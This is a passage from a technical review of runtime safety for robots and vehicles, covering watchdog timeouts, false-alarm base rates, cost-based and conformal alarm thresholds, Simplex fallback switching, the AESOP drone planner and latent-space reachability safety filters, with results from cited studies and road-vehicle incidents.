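In the earlier example, the newest approved image is 1.5 seconds old when the next answer arrives, because the interval is 1 second and inference takes 0.5. A timeout shorter than 1.5 seconds would stop the robot constantly. A timeout just over 2.5 seconds tolerates one lost answer and keeps the total distance at about 4.5 metres, whether the robot stops because of a crash, an outage or a hazard that the model flags. The timeout gives no protection if the model outputs "continue" for an image that shows a hazard.

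The timeout also has to allow for the model's slower answers. If 5% of answers arrive too late and the robot checks once a second, a watchdog that tolerates no late answers would start the fallback about three times a minute. But a timeout long enough for a ten-second cloud model would let the robot travel more than 15 metres on one old image. Slow cloud models are therefore poorly suited to giving a robot continuous permission to move. They fit better in a design like AESOP's, where an onboard detector does the routine checks and the robot slows down while it waits for the larger model's answer. If the connection fails during that wait, the robot should start a fallback that needs no network.

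An approval becomes less reliable as it ages, even before the timer expires. A person walking at 1.5 metres per second can come 3.75 metres closer in 2.5 seconds, possibly from outside the camera's view. The robot can allow for this by staying farther from people and blind corners as the approval ages, or by slowing down until a new one arrives.

An old "hazard" verdict should stand until a newer image shows that the path is clear. A spill may have been cleaned up since the image was taken, but acting on the old verdict usually causes only an unnecessary fallback. Every answer therefore needs to include the time its image was taken. When requests overlap, a slow "continue" about an earlier image can arrive after a "hazard" about a later one, and a program that acted on the latest message to arrive would cancel a correct alarm.

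## False alarms, missed hazards and where to set the threshold

A monitor that responds in time is still of little use if nearly all its alarms are false. When hazards are rare, this happens even with monitors that look accurate in tests. Lowering the alarm threshold catches more hazards but also causes more false alarms.

### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a monitor decides once a second and wrongly flags 1% of harmless observations. It makes 3,600 decisions an hour, so it raises about 36 false alarms an hour. If a hazard appears once in 100 hours and the monitor's recall is 90%, those 100 hours bring about 3,600 false alarms and an average of 0.9 real ones:

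share of alarms that are real = 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 3,600) ≈ 1 in 4,000

Better recall hardly helps, because even a monitor that caught every hazard would still raise about 3,600 false alarms for each real one. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 400,000 decisions.

This problem is often hard to see in tests because they contain so many hazards. The driving monitor that Runwal and colleagues tested had a precision of about 38% on video, but more than a quarter of the samples were hazardous. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested failure detectors for VLAs on a real arm that failed more often than it succeeded. It rated them by F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision and recall. For one policy, an existing detector averaged 0.41 across a range of thresholds and the paper's improved version averaged 0.54, but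 flagging every run would have scored 0.73. If only one run in 100 failed, flagging every run would score about 0.02.

### Weighing the two errors

The right threshold depends on what each error costs. Let p be the probability of a hazard, given everything the monitor has observed. Let F be the cost of an unnecessary fallback and M the cost of missing a hazard. If the fallback always prevents the harm, the expected costs are:

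cost of switching = (1 − p) × F

cost of continuing = p × M

The robot should switch when continuing costs more, which happens when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

If the fallback prevents the harm only some of the time, M should be multiplied by that fraction, which raises the threshold.

The table applies the rule to three robots, using invented costs. Only the ratio between the two costs matters. The last column gives the highest false-alarm rate at which a single alarm would justify the fallback, assuming one decision a second, one hazard in 100 hours and 90% recall.

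| Robot and fallback | Cost of false alarm | Cost of miss | Switch if p exceeds | Highest false-alarm rate per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse cart stops | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| Car stops in its motorway lane | 5 | 100 | 4.8% | 0.005% |
| Arm holding hot liquid stops abruptly | 10 | 100 | 9.1% | 0.0025% |
| The same arm slows down and keeps the cup level | 1 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.025% |

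The cart loses a minute if it stops needlessly, but driving through a spill could ruin goods or injure someone. A needless stop on a motorway is much worse, and the table uses an assumed 5% chance that it causes a crash as bad as the one it is meant to prevent. The arm's abrupt stop can splash the liquid on a person nearby. A gentler stop has a lower threshold because it does less harm when the alarm is false, although it may take too long to prevent a burn.

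An alarm from the monitor with the 1% false-alarm rate doesn't justify any of these fallbacks. An alarm multiplies the odds of a hazard by the recall divided by the false-alarm rate, which is 90 here. That raises the odds from 1 in 360,000 to 1 in 4,000, or 0.025%, which is half the cart's threshold for stopping. If slowing down works as well as stopping and costs a tenth as much, its threshold is 0.005%, so the cart should slow down and check again.

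More frequent hazards justify more false alarms. If the arm worked close to people and met a hazard every hour instead of every 100 hours, the rates in the last column would be 100 times higher.

### Confirming an alarm over several frames

Designers often require several detections in a row before the robot reacts. If errors were independent from frame to frame, requiring three detections would reduce the 1% false-alarm rate to one in a million:

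0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

At one decision a second, that is one false alarm in about 278 hours. But the monitor would also have to recognise a real hazard three times, so its recall on a hazard visible for just three frames would fall from 90% to 73%:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

A less strict rule requires detections in two out of three frames. If errors were independent, it would flag about 0.03% of harmless three-frame groups and catch 97% of hazards.

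Errors on neighbouring frames are not independent, because the frames show nearly the same thing. If a monitor mistakes a shiny floor for a spill, it will probably make the same mistake a second later. Suppose each false flag has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The chance of three in a row is then

0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064

This is 6,400 times the rate for independent errors. The 36 false flags an hour now come in about seven bursts, and between four and five of those last long enough to trigger the fallback. Confirmation therefore removes about a third of the needless stops instead of nearly all. Recall also falls less than the calculation for independent frames suggests, since a monitor that recognises a spill once will usually recognise it again. If it doesn't recognise the spill, more frames of the same view are unlikely to help.

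Confirmation over several steps still helps with brief errors. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) compared a score from the current step alone with a sum over recent steps. The single-step score raised false alarms on most successful runs and detected failures only slightly earlier. When scores were summed over the whole run, failed runs had higher totals simply because they lasted longer, and the alarm came late.

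Adding a second kind of evidence can help more than adding another frame, provided that the two kinds aren't usually wrong in the same cases. FIPER, a monitor from Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when the scene looks unfamiliar and the policy's planned motions are also uncertain. This avoids many false alarms in new scenes that the policy can handle.

### Setting the threshold from successful runs

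The cost rule needs the probability of a hazard, which is hard to estimate if that hazard has never occurred. Many teams therefore choose an acceptable false-alarm rate and calibrate the threshold on successful runs. Even *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (2026), which predicts a robot's probability of success, sets its stopping threshold this way rather than from costs.

The usual method is conformal prediction. The team collects n successful runs that it did not use to train the monitor, records the highest score in each run and sorts those peaks from lowest to highest. It then chooses α, the largest acceptable false-alarm rate per successful run. The threshold is the k-th lowest peak, where

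k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 19 calibration runs and α at 10%, k is 18. A new successful run can raise an alarm only if its peak is among the two highest of the 20. If every ordering of the 20 runs is equally likely, the chance of a false alarm is at most 2 in 20, or 10%. This assumption, called exchangeability, is reasonable when the new run comes from the same robot, tasks and conditions as the calibration runs.

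The method works with any distribution of scores, but it needs enough runs. Ten runs cannot support a bound below 1 in 11, or about 9%, and a 1% bound needs at least 99 runs. Some papers skip the small correction that turns n into n + 1, including *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which describes the resulting error level as approximate. A threshold that changes during the run, like the one in Foresight, can have the same kind of guarantee.

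The basic calibration method needs independent samples, but the steps within one run are correlated, as *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* explains. Calibrating on whole runs, using one peak score from each, avoids this problem because only the runs have to be exchangeable. It also bounds the chance of any false alarm during a run, which is more useful than a bound on each decision. With a 1% false-alarm rate per decision, a run of 300 independent decisions would have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm.

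### Why the bound does not cover misses

The calibration uses only successful runs, so it gives no information about how the monitor scores failures. A monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy any bound on false alarms while missing every hazard.

In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) recorded a two-armed robot handling cables in a data centre while a technician steered it from more than 7,000 miles away. They calibrated several detectors to accept 85% of normal runs, then tested them on other normal runs and on nine failures, mostly dropped cables.

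| What the detector scores | Normal runs accepted | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty of a world model | 88% | 95% |
| Error in reconstructing the image | 81% | 46% |
| Smoothness of the motion | 65% | 25% |

The first two detectors had similar false-alarm rates, but one caught twice as many failures as the other. The figures are averages over 32 random splits of only 14 normal runs, with seven for calibration and seven for testing. The share of normal runs that the best detector accepted had a standard deviation of 17 percentage points across the splits, so a team that calibrates on a single set of seven runs could get a false-alarm rate far from its target.

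The bound α limits the share of successful runs that raise an alarm, not the share of alarms that are false. The two are easy to confuse. *SAFE* (2025), which presents a failure detector for VLAs, describes crossing the threshold as grounds to declare a failure with "nominal confidence" 1 − α. Suppose α is 5%, one run in 100 fails and the monitor catches 90% of failures. Then 100 runs would produce about 5 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about 15% of the alarms would be real.

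Römer and colleagues state that their guarantee covers successes but not failures. They tested FIPER on five tasks, three simulated and two real, with bounds between 1% and 10%, and averaged the results. These results show that keeping the guarantee may involve a trade-off.

| FIPER's threshold | Has a guarantee | Failures caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from each run's peak | Yes | 59% | 13% |
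| Changing over time, from whole runs | Yes | 72% | 16% |
| Changing over time, from each step separately | No | 91% | 35% |

The team used the third threshold for its main results because it gave the best balance of accuracy and early warning. When either signal alone could raise an alarm, the second threshold caught 98% of failures but also flagged 82% of successful runs.

Both versions with a guaranteed limit on false alarms flagged more successful runs than even the loosest setting allowed. The tests included altered scenes, such as blocks of a different size, so the new runs were not exchangeable with the calibration runs. The team also used the same runs to train part of the monitor and to set its threshold, and had only ten successful runs for each real task.

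A working robot will also meet changes like these. Ward and colleagues list worn hardware, drifting sensors and changes in how operators behave. New tasks are a problem too, because the team can't calibrate on a task it doesn't yet have. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) reports that successful runs had similar scores on familiar and unfamiliar tasks, which is encouraging but doesn't restore the guarantee.

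One partial remedy is to calibrate on deliberately varied runs, which Rajaprakash and colleagues created by adding clutter, unfamiliar objects and reworded instructions. On the real arm, using these runs only for calibration raised the existing detector's F1 from 0.41 to 0.45, while using them only for training raised it to 0.58. Improving the detector's score therefore helped more than improving its threshold in that case, though the pattern was less clear with a second policy. The varied runs only approximate future conditions, and the team does not claim that the two are exchangeable.

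### What needless stops have cost

In a warehouse, a needless stop mainly wastes time. If each of the 36 false alarms an hour stops a cart for 20 seconds, the cart loses 12 minutes every hour. Carts queued behind it in a narrow aisle also lose time.

On roads, the harm from a false alarm depends heavily on how the car reacts. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) spent more than four years investigating Teslas that slowed for no apparent reason. Its closing record, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and about 25,900 reports. Drivers typically said the car lost 10 to 20 miles per hour within three seconds, and that they then pressed the accelerator to override the braking. NHTSA identified no collisions but did not rule out a defect. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road, which could mislead a camera for many frames in a row.

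Needless emergency braking appears to have done more harm. Carrier Management (2024) reported that NHTSA, which was investigating about 3 million Hondas, had received reports of 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related to such braking. For two other Honda models, NHTSA lists 475 reports, three crashes and eight injuries. These figures come from complaints, so they don't give the chance that one needless stop causes a crash, which the cost rule requires.

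False alarms can also affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off its traffic lights. Waymo's taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests slowed the replies, which added to the congestion. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes taxis that froze and caused traffic jams, and a commentary from Stanford CIS notes that some blocked each other. The average request rate would not have predicted this surge, because a single outage affected many cars at once. Waymo paused the service and later gave its cars more information about outages so that they would hesitate less.

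People who answer alarms may stop taking them seriously, a problem known as alarm fatigue. With the monitor from the first example, an operator would see a real alarm about once every 111 hours, after dismissing about 4,000 false ones. If the operator began ignoring half of all alarms, the system's effective recall would fall from 90% to 45%. The Tesla drivers who pressed the accelerator were apparently right to do so, but a driver who did it out of habit could override a necessary stop.

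Raising the threshold to reduce false alarms makes missed hazards more likely. In March 2026, NHTSA moved another Tesla investigation to a more advanced stage, this time because a monitor may have failed to raise an alarm. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers about 3.2 million cars whose software is supposed to detect when poor visibility has degraded its performance and warn the driver. Waymo has also had trouble with missed hazards. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* reports a November 2026 recall over closed freeway lanes and intersections under manual control, after incidents that included a taxi trying to drive past a moving police roadblock.

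## Switching from the learned policy to the fallback controller

An alarm helps only if the fallback can still work when it takes over. Engineers had a rule for timing the switch long before VLMs, but it assumes that the robot can measure the danger.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture dates from the 1990s, and Lui Sha, one of its developers, gave a well-known account of it in 2001. It is meant for systems that depend on software nobody can fully verify. A capable but unverified controller normally runs the machine, a simpler, verified one stands by, and a decision module chooses between them.

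*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs. One is fast but too complex to verify, and the other, Bubble Sort, is slow but verified. A small verified program times the fast program and checks its output, which is much easier than sorting. If the output is wrong or late, Bubble Sort sorts the list instead, so the final list is always in order.

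It is often impossible to tell whether a command to a moving machine is correct, so the decision module checks where the command would leave the machine. If the verified controller could still keep the machine safe from there, the module allows the command, even if it is poor. Otherwise, the verified controller takes over. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight software is new and complex, but should keep the aircraft within the range that a second controller, based on the older 747's control laws, can handle.

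*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) gives the usual definitions. A state, such as a position and speed, is admissible if it satisfies every safety limit. It is recoverable if the verified controller can start there and keep the machine in recoverable states. The verified controller must take over while the state is still recoverable. Waiting until the state is inadmissible would be too late, because a moving machine can't stop instantly.

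Suppose a cart is driving towards a wall at its top speed, v, of 1.5 metres per second and can brake at a = 1.5 metres per second squared. Any distance d greater than zero is admissible, but the state is recoverable only if

d ≥ v² ÷ (2 × a) = 0.75 metres

If the decision module checks 20 times a second, the cart can travel another 0.075 metres before the next check. The module must therefore switch at the first check at which the wall is less than 0.825 metres away.

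For more complicated machines, finding the boundary is the hard part. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) derives the switching condition automatically from a mathematical proof that the verified controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces advance verification of the fallback controller with checks made while the system runs, so the fallback can be a neural network, which would be difficult to verify beforehand.

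### When the danger is not in the robot's state

These methods all use quantities the robot can measure to calculate when to switch. But the cart's position and speed are the same whether the floor ahead is wet or dry, so a decision module with no variable for spills lets the cart drive on.

*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) measured a similar blind spot. In 108 simulated drives, Tsai and Hariri gave a car faulty commands, such as to skip a checkpoint or enter a restricted zone. A Simplex monitor that checked only driving safety detected none of these faults, and 44% of the missions succeeded, the same as with no monitor. A monitor that also predicted mission progress detected faults in 59% of the drives and raised the success rate to 73%. This second monitor used rules written in advance rather than a VLM, so it would not have recognised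 a hazard outside those rules.

A VLM can supply the missing information. If it reports a spill four metres ahead, the decision module can treat the spill's edge like the wall and apply the usual rule. But the rule works only if the VLM recognises the spill before the cart reaches its last safe braking point.

A semantic trigger weakens the main attraction of Simplex, which is that nobody has to trust the complex component, because the decision module now depends on a complex, fallible model. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their harbour system, where the component that chooses a fallback manoeuvre starts only after an alert from elsewhere and so offers no protection against a missed alert. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, recommend that perception models report "unknown" when their output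 is uncertain, so that later components do not treat a guess as a fact.

Tests can also make a switch look more useful than it is. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) describes a Simplex-style supervisor for a driving VLA, with a fallback that cuts speed by 40% and forbids lane changes. The conditions for switching never occurred on the benchmark, so any effect of the supervisor came from limits on steering and throttle that applied during normal driving. The results therefore don't show whether the switch works.

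### How AESOP keeps its fallbacks within reach

Because a semantic alarm can come at any moment, the robot must always have a fallback it can reach. AESOP, the drone system that Sinha and colleagues built in 2024, maintains one with model predictive control. At each step, the drone plans several seconds ahead, carries out only the first command and then plans again. It computes one nominal path to the landing pad and several recovery paths, each leading to a different recovery set.

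In the table, xᵢ(k) and uᵢ(k) are the planned state and command on path i after k steps, and path 0 is the nominal path. T is the planning horizon and K is the longest time the slow reasoner may take, both in steps.

| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| xᵢ(k + 1) = f(xᵢ(k), uᵢ(k)) | Every path follows the drone's motion model, f. |
| xᵢ(k) and uᵢ(k) stay within their limits | No path requires a collision or an impossible command. |
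| xᵢ(0) = current state | Every path starts where the drone is now. |
| xᵢ(T + 1) is in recovery set i | Each recovery path reaches its own recovery set in time. |
| uᵢ(0) = u₀(0) | Each recovery path starts with the same command as the nominal path. |
| uᵢ(k) = uⱼ(k) for the first K steps | All recovery paths use the same commands until the slow reasoner has had time to answer. |

The planner chooses the set of paths with the best nominal path. Because the paths share their first command, each step towards the pad is also the first step of a fallback. The planner therefore cannot choose a command that would put every fallback out of reach, even if no other command makes progress.

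After the fast detector raises an alarm, the drone follows the stretch that all the recovery paths share, usually slowing down, because the slow reasoner has not yet picked a fallback and may not pick one. During this time, the planner keeps the list of fallbacks fixed and counts down both K and T. If the reasoner picks a landing site, the drone drops the other paths and goes there. If it classifies the anomaly as harmless, the drone speeds up again towards the pad.

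Sinha and colleagues prove a theorem about this procedure. It has four premises:

- At the start, the planner can find a set of paths that includes at least one fallback.
- The drone moves exactly as the motion model predicts.
- The slow reasoner answers within K steps.
- The drone can remain in each recovery set indefinitely without breaking its limits.

If these conditions hold, the drone always stays within its state and command limits and can always reach at least one fallback. If the slow reasoner chooses a fallback after an alarm at step t, the drone is in the corresponding recovery set from step t + T + 1 onwards.

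The proof is by induction. Suppose the drone has a valid recovery path now. After it carries out the first command, the rest of that path is still valid but one step too short. The drone can fill the last step by staying in the recovery set, which the fourth premise allows. So if the drone has a valid path now, it will have one at every later step.

The theorem does not cover a hazard that the fast detector misses, or a poor choice by the slow reasoner. A landing site can also satisfy the fourth premise and still be dangerous, because the premise requires only that the drone can stay there, not that the site is free of people. Before an alarm, the theorem guarantees only one reachable fallback. If the only reachable fallback is a burning roof, the reasoner has no good alternative. For the simulated trials, the team made the planner keep at least two fallbacks within reach.

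### The 500 drone trials

The team compared three planners in 500 simulated flights. The drone started at rest and could fly at up to 1.5 metres per second in each direction. A dangerous anomaly appeared between one and four seconds into the flight. Two grassy fields lay close to the start, and a rooftop and a parking lot lay about five metres further on. A flight counted as a success if the drone safely reached the site the slow reasoner had chosen.

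| Planner | Keeps recovery paths before an alarm | Allows for the reasoner's delay | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple planner | No | No | 15% |
| Fallback-Safe MPC, an earlier method | Yes | No | 23% |
| AESOP | Yes | Yes | 100% |

In one flight, the alarm came after 3 seconds, and the reasoner chose a grassy field 1.5 seconds later. The simple planner had kept flying towards the pad, so the drone could no longer get back to the field and crashed outside the landing areas. Fallback-Safe MPC had kept the fields within reach until the alarm, but it also flew on while waiting for the reasoner's answer. By the time the answer arrived, only the rooftop and parking lot were reachable, so it crashed too. AESOP slowed down and reached the field.

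The comparison shows that keeping recovery paths helps little if the planner ignores the time needed to choose between them. AESOP's perfect score is less informative because the trials largely met the theorem's premises. In particular, they assumed that every answer would arrive within 1.5 seconds, but GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 3.1 seconds on the real drone's prompts.

If the answer comes later than K, the shared stretch has ended and the recovery paths lead to different places. The theorem no longer applies, and the published algorithm has no rule for this case. A designer could choose a default fallback in advance and have the drone take it when time runs out. The drone could still reach that fallback, since every path on the list stays valid until the end of the shared stretch. But it would lose the benefit of the reasoner's choice, which matters if the default site is the one on fire.

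A larger K makes late answers rarer but restricts the drone more, because every fallback on the list has to stay within reach for longer. For the real flights, the team set K at 4.3 seconds, extended the planning horizon from 4 to 10 seconds and kept the drone below 1 metre per second. Those flights also did not meet the theorem's second premise, because the motion model left out ground effect, the extra lift that a drone gets close to a surface. Ground effect pushed the drone noticeably upwards as it tried to land on the alternative site, but the drone still landed.

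### Two Simplex designs from 2026

An inaccurate motion model can do much more harm than that. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tested a Simplex design on a wheeled delivery robot that had to stay within one metre of its path. Their design has several verified controllers instead of one, and the tests used two. One could recover from a wider range of positions and headings, while the other drove faster.

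Before deployment, the team calculated the states from which each verified controller could provably return the robot to the path, with separate results for different curves. While the robot drives, the decision module predicts its next state under the unverified controller. The unverified controller keeps running as long as either verified controller could recover from that state. After a switch, recovery usually starts with the slower verified controller and passes to the faster one once it is safe to do so. During a recovery, control can pass only to a faster controller, so the two cannot keep switching back and forth.

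The team then reversed the unverified controller's steering for three seconds at a time. In 1,000 simulated runs using the same simple motion model as the proofs, the robot never strayed more than 0.97 metres when both controllers were available. Predicting one step (0.05 seconds) ahead was enough in these simulations, but not on the real robot. The table gives the largest deviation from the path across three circular tracks.

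| Prediction | Wider-range controller | Faster controller | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 11.4 m | 9.5 m | 10.8 m |
| 0.25 s | 1.7 m | 2.3 m | 2.0 m |
| 0.5 s | 0.94 m | 0.94 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | 0.57 m | 0.68 m | 0.58 m |

The simple model ignores effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. Looking further ahead compensates for these errors by making the module switch earlier, but the team chose how far to look by experiment rather than by proof. With a lookahead of 0.5 seconds, each controller alone kept the robot within one metre, but the robot exceeded that limit in 3 of 43 interventions when both were used. Using both left the unverified controller in charge for longer in simulation, but it also reduced the margin for error on the real robot.

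The design then supervised a neural network on an outdoor route, predicting 0.6 seconds ahead. The module intervened about once per run, for roughly a second, and the robot stayed within 0.41 metres of its path. Each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The trigger depends only on the robot's distance from the path and its heading, so it would not respond to a spill on the path.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) addresses a different weakness, the tendency of simple safety layers to stop too often. Its predecessor, Perception Simplex, has a verified LiDAR detector that is guaranteed to find any obstacle above a minimum height, which increases with distance. If the car's learned system misses a nearby obstacle, the safety layer brakes to a full stop, even if the obstacle is in the next lane.

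The new design lets the safety layer use the learned system's lane detection to brake for obstacles in the car's own lane, only release the throttle for those in adjacent lanes, and ignore the rest. When the safety layer rejects an action, it can also report the obstacle to the planner so the planner can propose a safe one.

Safety standards normally forbid a safety layer to rely on unverified output, because a fault could spread into it. Bansal and colleagues prove that lane detection is acceptable if it is independent of obstacle detection, meaning that neither feeds into the other. The original guarantee then still holds when obstacle detection is the only thing that fails. The protection is weaker when both fail. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane fault makes the car's final decision unsafe, f₂ the same chance for an obstacle fault, and f₃ the chance that a lane fault spreads to the safety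 layer. If both faults occur, the chance of an unsafe decision is

Perception Simplex: f₁

Synergistic Simplex: f₁ + f₂ × f₃ × (1 − f₁)

no safety layer: f₁ + f₂ × (1 − f₁)

If all three were 50%, these would be 50%, 62.5% and 75%. The independence assumption is also questionable in the tests, because a single neural network produced both outputs and a fault in the parts they share could affect both at once.

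In simulated drives where the learned system missed an obstacle in the car's lane, it crashed in all ten runs, while both Simplex designs stopped in time. With the obstacle in the next lane, Perception Simplex completed one of ten runs and the new design completed seven, all without a collision. In a separate simulator, where the planner could respond to warnings, the car completed 29 of 39 runs with an obstacle in its lane. These guarantees assume working sensors and obstacles that do not move towards the car. This trigger isn't semantic either, because the LiDAR detector would stop the car for any large enough object but can't distinguish a burning one from a harmless one.

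### Returning to normal operation

In *Synergistic Simplex*, a learned component can make the robot less cautious, so its mistakes can remove protection. The same is true of a VLM that can clear alarms. If it wrongly clears a real alarm, the robot goes back towards the hazard, whereas a false alarm leads to an unnecessary fallback.

If the same threshold raises and clears the alarm, the robot may switch back and forth between the learned policy and the fallback controller. Suppose the threshold is 0.80 and four successive scores are 0.82, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78. The robot brakes, drives on, brakes and drives on again. Hysteresis prevents this by using a stricter threshold for returning to the learned policy. If the alarm clears only below 0.60, the robot stays stopped throughout.

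Rapid switching can be dangerous. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) notes that alternating between two controllers can make a robot unstable even if each is stable alone. It therefore requires the verified controller to stay in control for a minimum time. Jäger and colleagues instead return control when the robot is close enough to its path and heading in nearly the right direction. They tried three settings for how much closer to the path it had to be and found no consistent difference, probably because the conditions for switching and returning were already far apart.

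A minimum time works less well for a semantic hazard such as a fire, which may still be burning when the timer expires. Mahato and Ren tested a simple timed controller with their OpenVLA monitor. A warning started after two high scores in a row, lasted three steps and was followed by a five-step pause. With part of the camera's view blocked, two versions of the monitor started about 6.5 and 7 warnings per episode. Mahato and Ren used the controller only to test the scores, but it shows how a timer can turn one lasting problem into a series of short alarms.

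Clearing the alarm when the fast detector's score falls is also risky, because the fallback can move the hazard out of view. If a drone backs away from a burning pad until its camera no longer shows the pad, the score drops. If that clears the alarm, the drone flies back, detects the fire and retreats again. Neither a timer nor a stricter threshold reliably prevents this loop. The monitor should therefore store the hazard's location and clear the alarm only if a new image shows that place.

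*ActFovea* (2026), a safeguard for VLAs, applies a similar principle to unreliable camera input. If the images appear old or replayed, it holds the robot still until it has enough fresh evidence. It also keeps the gripper's last command during the hold so that the arm does not drop what it is carrying.

In AESOP, only the slow reasoner can clear an alarm, and only before a fallback begins. Once the reasoner has chosen a landing site, the drone goes there and stays, and the algorithm cannot resume the original task. This prevents switching back and forth after a real alarm, but it also means someone has to restart the delivery. Harmless objects can still cause repeated delays. If the reasoner dismisses a keyboard and the fast detector flags it again at the next step, the algorithm starts a new query and the drone slows down again.

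A cautious design would let any component raise an alarm but restrict which ones can clear it. The nominal policy should not be able to clear alarms, since they may concern its own behaviour. The slow reasoner could clear minor alarms after seeing a new image of the same place, and a person could clear alarms where a mistake might injure someone. Under these rules, the robot will sometimes wait longer than necessary, particularly if one operator supervises many robots.

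When the nominal policy takes over again, it should discard any commands it planned before the alarm. The robot has moved since then, and commands that would have lifted a cup from the robot's old position may knock it over from the new one.

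## Recovery controllers learned in a world model's latent space

Most of the fallback controllers described so far rely on hand-written equations of motion. Such equations exist for a cart near a wall, but nobody has useful ones for sweets falling out of an open bag. Since 2025, several research groups have instead trained the recovery controller inside a world model. A single calculation then determines both when to override the nominal policy and what the robot should do next. Predictive alarms leave the second decision to a separate controller.

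### States from which failure is certain

Suppose a car is driving towards the edge of a quay, needs 25 metres to stop and has no room to turn. If the edge is 20 metres away, the car will go over whatever the driver does, even though it is still on the quay.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds all such states. It starts from a failure set, here every position past the edge, and computes the unsafe set, the states from which every available course of action ends in failure. *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (2025) calls the unsafe set by its technical name, the backward reachable set.

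The method needs a margin function ℓ(s), which is negative when state s is a failure and positive otherwise. For the car, ℓ can be the distance to the edge. The safety value V(s) is the smallest margin the car will ever have if it acts as well as possible from s onwards. At 40 metres V is 15, because the car can stop with 15 metres to spare. At 20 metres it is −5. The value satisfies

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

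where f(s, a) is the state that follows if the robot takes action a in state s. In words, the value is either the margin now or the best value within reach at the next step, whichever is lower. Solving the equation gives an alarm, which goes off when V gets close to zero, and a fallback, which always takes the action with the highest next value. In a Simplex design, by contrast, the engineers first build the fallback controller and then work out where it is safe.

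An exact solution usually requires a grid covering every possible state. Such a grid is feasible when three numbers describe the state, but not when the state is a camera image.

### The same calculation on latent states

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, replaced the car's position and speed with the latent state of a world model. Building their latent safety filter takes five steps:

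1. Train a world model on recorded runs. Its encoder produces the latent states, and its transition model predicts the next one.
2. Label the recorded images according to whether they show a failure.
3. Train a small classifier on those labels to output a positive number for safe latent states and a negative one for failures. This is the margin function.
4. Solve the safety equation by reinforcement learning on runs that the world model generates, known as its imagination. The robot doesn't have to spill anything more during this step.
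5. While the robot works, predict the latent state that would follow the nominal policy's next action. If its value is above a small threshold, carry out the action. Otherwise, let the learned safety policy act.

The equation in step 4 is

V(z) = (1 − γ) × ℓ(z) + γ × min{ ℓ(z), max over a of E[V(z′)] }

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The current latent state |
| ℓ(z) | The margin, negative if the classifier labels z a failure |
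| a | An action the robot could take |
| z′ | The next latent state that the world model predicts after a |
| E | An average over predictions, needed if the world model is random |
| γ | A discount factor, at least 0 and less than 1 |
| V(z) | The safety value of z |

The discount makes the learning settle on a single answer, but it also gives distant failures less weight. Suppose the margin is 1 before a crash and −1 once it happens. With γ at 0.9, a state six steps from a certain crash has a value of −0.06, but a state seven steps away has a value of +0.04 and looks safe. With γ at 0.9999, this error appears only when the crash is about 7,000 or more steps away, so designers raise γ close to 1 by the end of training.

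The filter predicts only one step ahead at run time because V already reflects later consequences, so it can respond to failures that develop slowly without generating a long video of the future.

### From toppled blocks to spilled sweets

Nakamura and colleagues first tested the filter on a simulated car with a round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. They trained the world model on 2,000 runs of random driving. The filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984 against the exact solution, compared with 0.987 for a learned filter that received the car's true position. The safety policy avoided the obstacle from 240 of 250 starting states where escape was possible. When the training runs contained no right turns, the filter wrongly classified states as unsafe if the car could avoid the obstacle only by turning right.

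In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. The arm was allowed to touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them, so a collision checker would have been unsuitable. In one failed run, the safety value turned negative at step 14, as the red blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not detect a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. The table gives the results of 50 trials per controller. SQRL is an older kind of filter that estimates the risk of failure.

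| Controller | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Did not finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task policy alone | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| SQRL, looser risk limit | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| SQRL, stricter risk limit | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

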